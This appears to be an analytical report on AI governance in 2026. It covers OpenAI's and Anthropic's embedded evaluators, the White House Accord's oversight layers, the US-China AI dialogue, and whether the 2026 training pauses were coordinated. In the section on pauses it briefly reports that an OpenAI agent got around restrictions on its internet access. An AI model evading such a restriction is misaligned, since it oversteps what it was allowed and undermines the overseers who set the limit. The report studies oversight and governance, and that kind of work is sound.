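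Critics of OpenAI's programme think it falls short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired said they were worried the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

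OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for companies to work with an independent outside evaluator. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the programme plausibly meets those commitments but not the stronger one Altman made earlier, on 12 September. A tracker that covered only the Accord would therefore record a kept promise, but adding Altman's commitment would change the result to a partial failure.

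A count of evaluators would be even less informative, because their arrangements with the companies differ so much. At Anthropic, METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of three, while those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. At OpenAI, Goodfire's main audience is the company's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

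AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, offers a better measure. It calls for evaluators to keep editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose what access they had. It also calls for several evaluator organisations inside each company. OpenAI does well on having several organisations and, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), lets Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work. Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture does badly on independence, because Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

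Evaluators' access is an input, and their influence on company decisions will be harder to measure. Apollo Research itself warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight. Researchers could record how many serious findings led a company to change a training run or a release, and how long that took. The first results should arrive soon, since Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an assessment of only six weeks. If OpenAI widens access after these pilots, its critics will have been too pessimistic about a new programme.

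### Channels and binding force

Governments now have several places to discuss AI risks. Nine countries and the European Union set up an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members can compare testing methods and run joint tests, which helps with the first task. But the network has no authority over developers, and China isn't a member, so it could hardly organise a worldwide pause.

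In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a direct line for reporting incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

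An incident line is useful only if someone uses it in time. The space agencies that watch for asteroids agreed in advance on a probability that triggers a warning. An AI incident line needs a similar threshold, or each government will decide for itself what counts as serious, probably when disclosure would be most embarrassing. The two sides could run drills to measure how long a message takes to reach someone with the authority to act, and later record the delay between real incidents and alerts. These delays would be more informative than the number of meetings, which would show only that officials still talk to each other.

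Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also gave a narrower version, that no "major" military operation should begin without human involvement, which could allow a drone to choose its own targets in a minor one. Xi's reported remarks about human control were more general. Xi had already agreed to some of this in November 2024, when he and Joe Biden affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

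Such a rule would be very hard for an outsider to verify. Satellites can count missile launchers, but a weapon that waits for a human order may look exactly like one that doesn't, and new software could turn the first into the second. The agreement is therefore useful mainly as assurance between two governments that already want to avoid an accidental war. If either expected an advantage from letting AI act alone, the agreement in its present form would do little to stop it.

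The dialogue may also depend on the two leaders personally. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump told Xi he expected no trouble between the two countries while both stayed in power. It also reports that China had threatened countermeasures against the new chip restrictions and that the summit brought no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A channel that survives a change of president or a serious trade dispute would be much stronger evidence of coordination capacity than one that works while the leaders are friendly.

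Binding force is separate from having a forum for talks, and can be assessed by asking who checks compliance, what happens after a violation, and how easily a member can leave. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, does poorly on all three. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord calls for four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. If two companies' auditors use different tests, passing one may mean something quite different from passing the other.

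The Accord may still change behaviour, but its effect depends on what each company would have done without it. Seventeen days before they signed, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to bring in evaluators, so for them this part of the Accord mostly repeated an existing plan. It could matter more for a signatory without such a plan. A useful comparison would record which of the four layers each company had before 29 September and which it had a year later.

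None of the Accord's four layers requires a company to slow down, so even perfect compliance would provide almost no evidence of whether developers could stop together.

### Were the 2026 pauses coordinated?

Several companies paused or delayed some of their AI work in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026). Anthropic announced a partial pause on 31 August. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Later that month, OpenAI paused most work with tool-using versions of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026).

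These pauses show that companies can stop costly work at short notice, which many people doubted. But they look more like separate decisions than a joint one. OpenAI and Anthropic were each dealing with incidents involving their own models, and they paused different activities for different periods. When describing Meta's delay, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The second step in Amodei's essay, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, was still a proposal in mid-September, after the August pauses had ended.

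The timing of the two pauses is the best evidence for coordination, but it isn't very strong. Suppose the chance of two pauses in the same month was 80% if the companies were coordinating and 40% if they weren't, since the Hugging Face attack gave everyone a reason to check their systems. The timing then favours coordination by 2 to 1. Suppose also that the chance of announcing no common terms was 10% for coordinating companies and 90% for companies acting separately. The lack of announced terms then favours separate decisions by 9 to 1, and the two pieces of evidence together favour separate decisions by 4.5 to 1. These probabilities are guesses, and fear of competition law might lead companies to coordinate without announcing it, which would weaken the second piece of evidence.

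Rivals' behavior during the pauses is another indicator. Google announced a new flagship model on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's second pause, according to *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (9to5Google, September 2026). The launch shows that Google felt free to carry on with at least part of its business. It doesn't prove that Google was still training at full speed, because a company can release a finished model while holding back its next one.

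The pauses were also short. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 4.2 months, or grows by about 8% in two weeks. A company can accept a delay of that size without knowing what its competitors will do. A year-long pause would be harder to accept without that knowledge, because on the same trend a rival that kept going would end the year with systems that could complete tasks about seven times as long.

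Companies would therefore find it much easier to agree on a longer pause if each could make its own restraint conditional on the others' and check whether the others were complying. METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its agreements allowed, it could confirm to each company that the other had stopped a particular kind of training, without revealing anything else. That would cover only two of the companies involved, and no Chinese ones.
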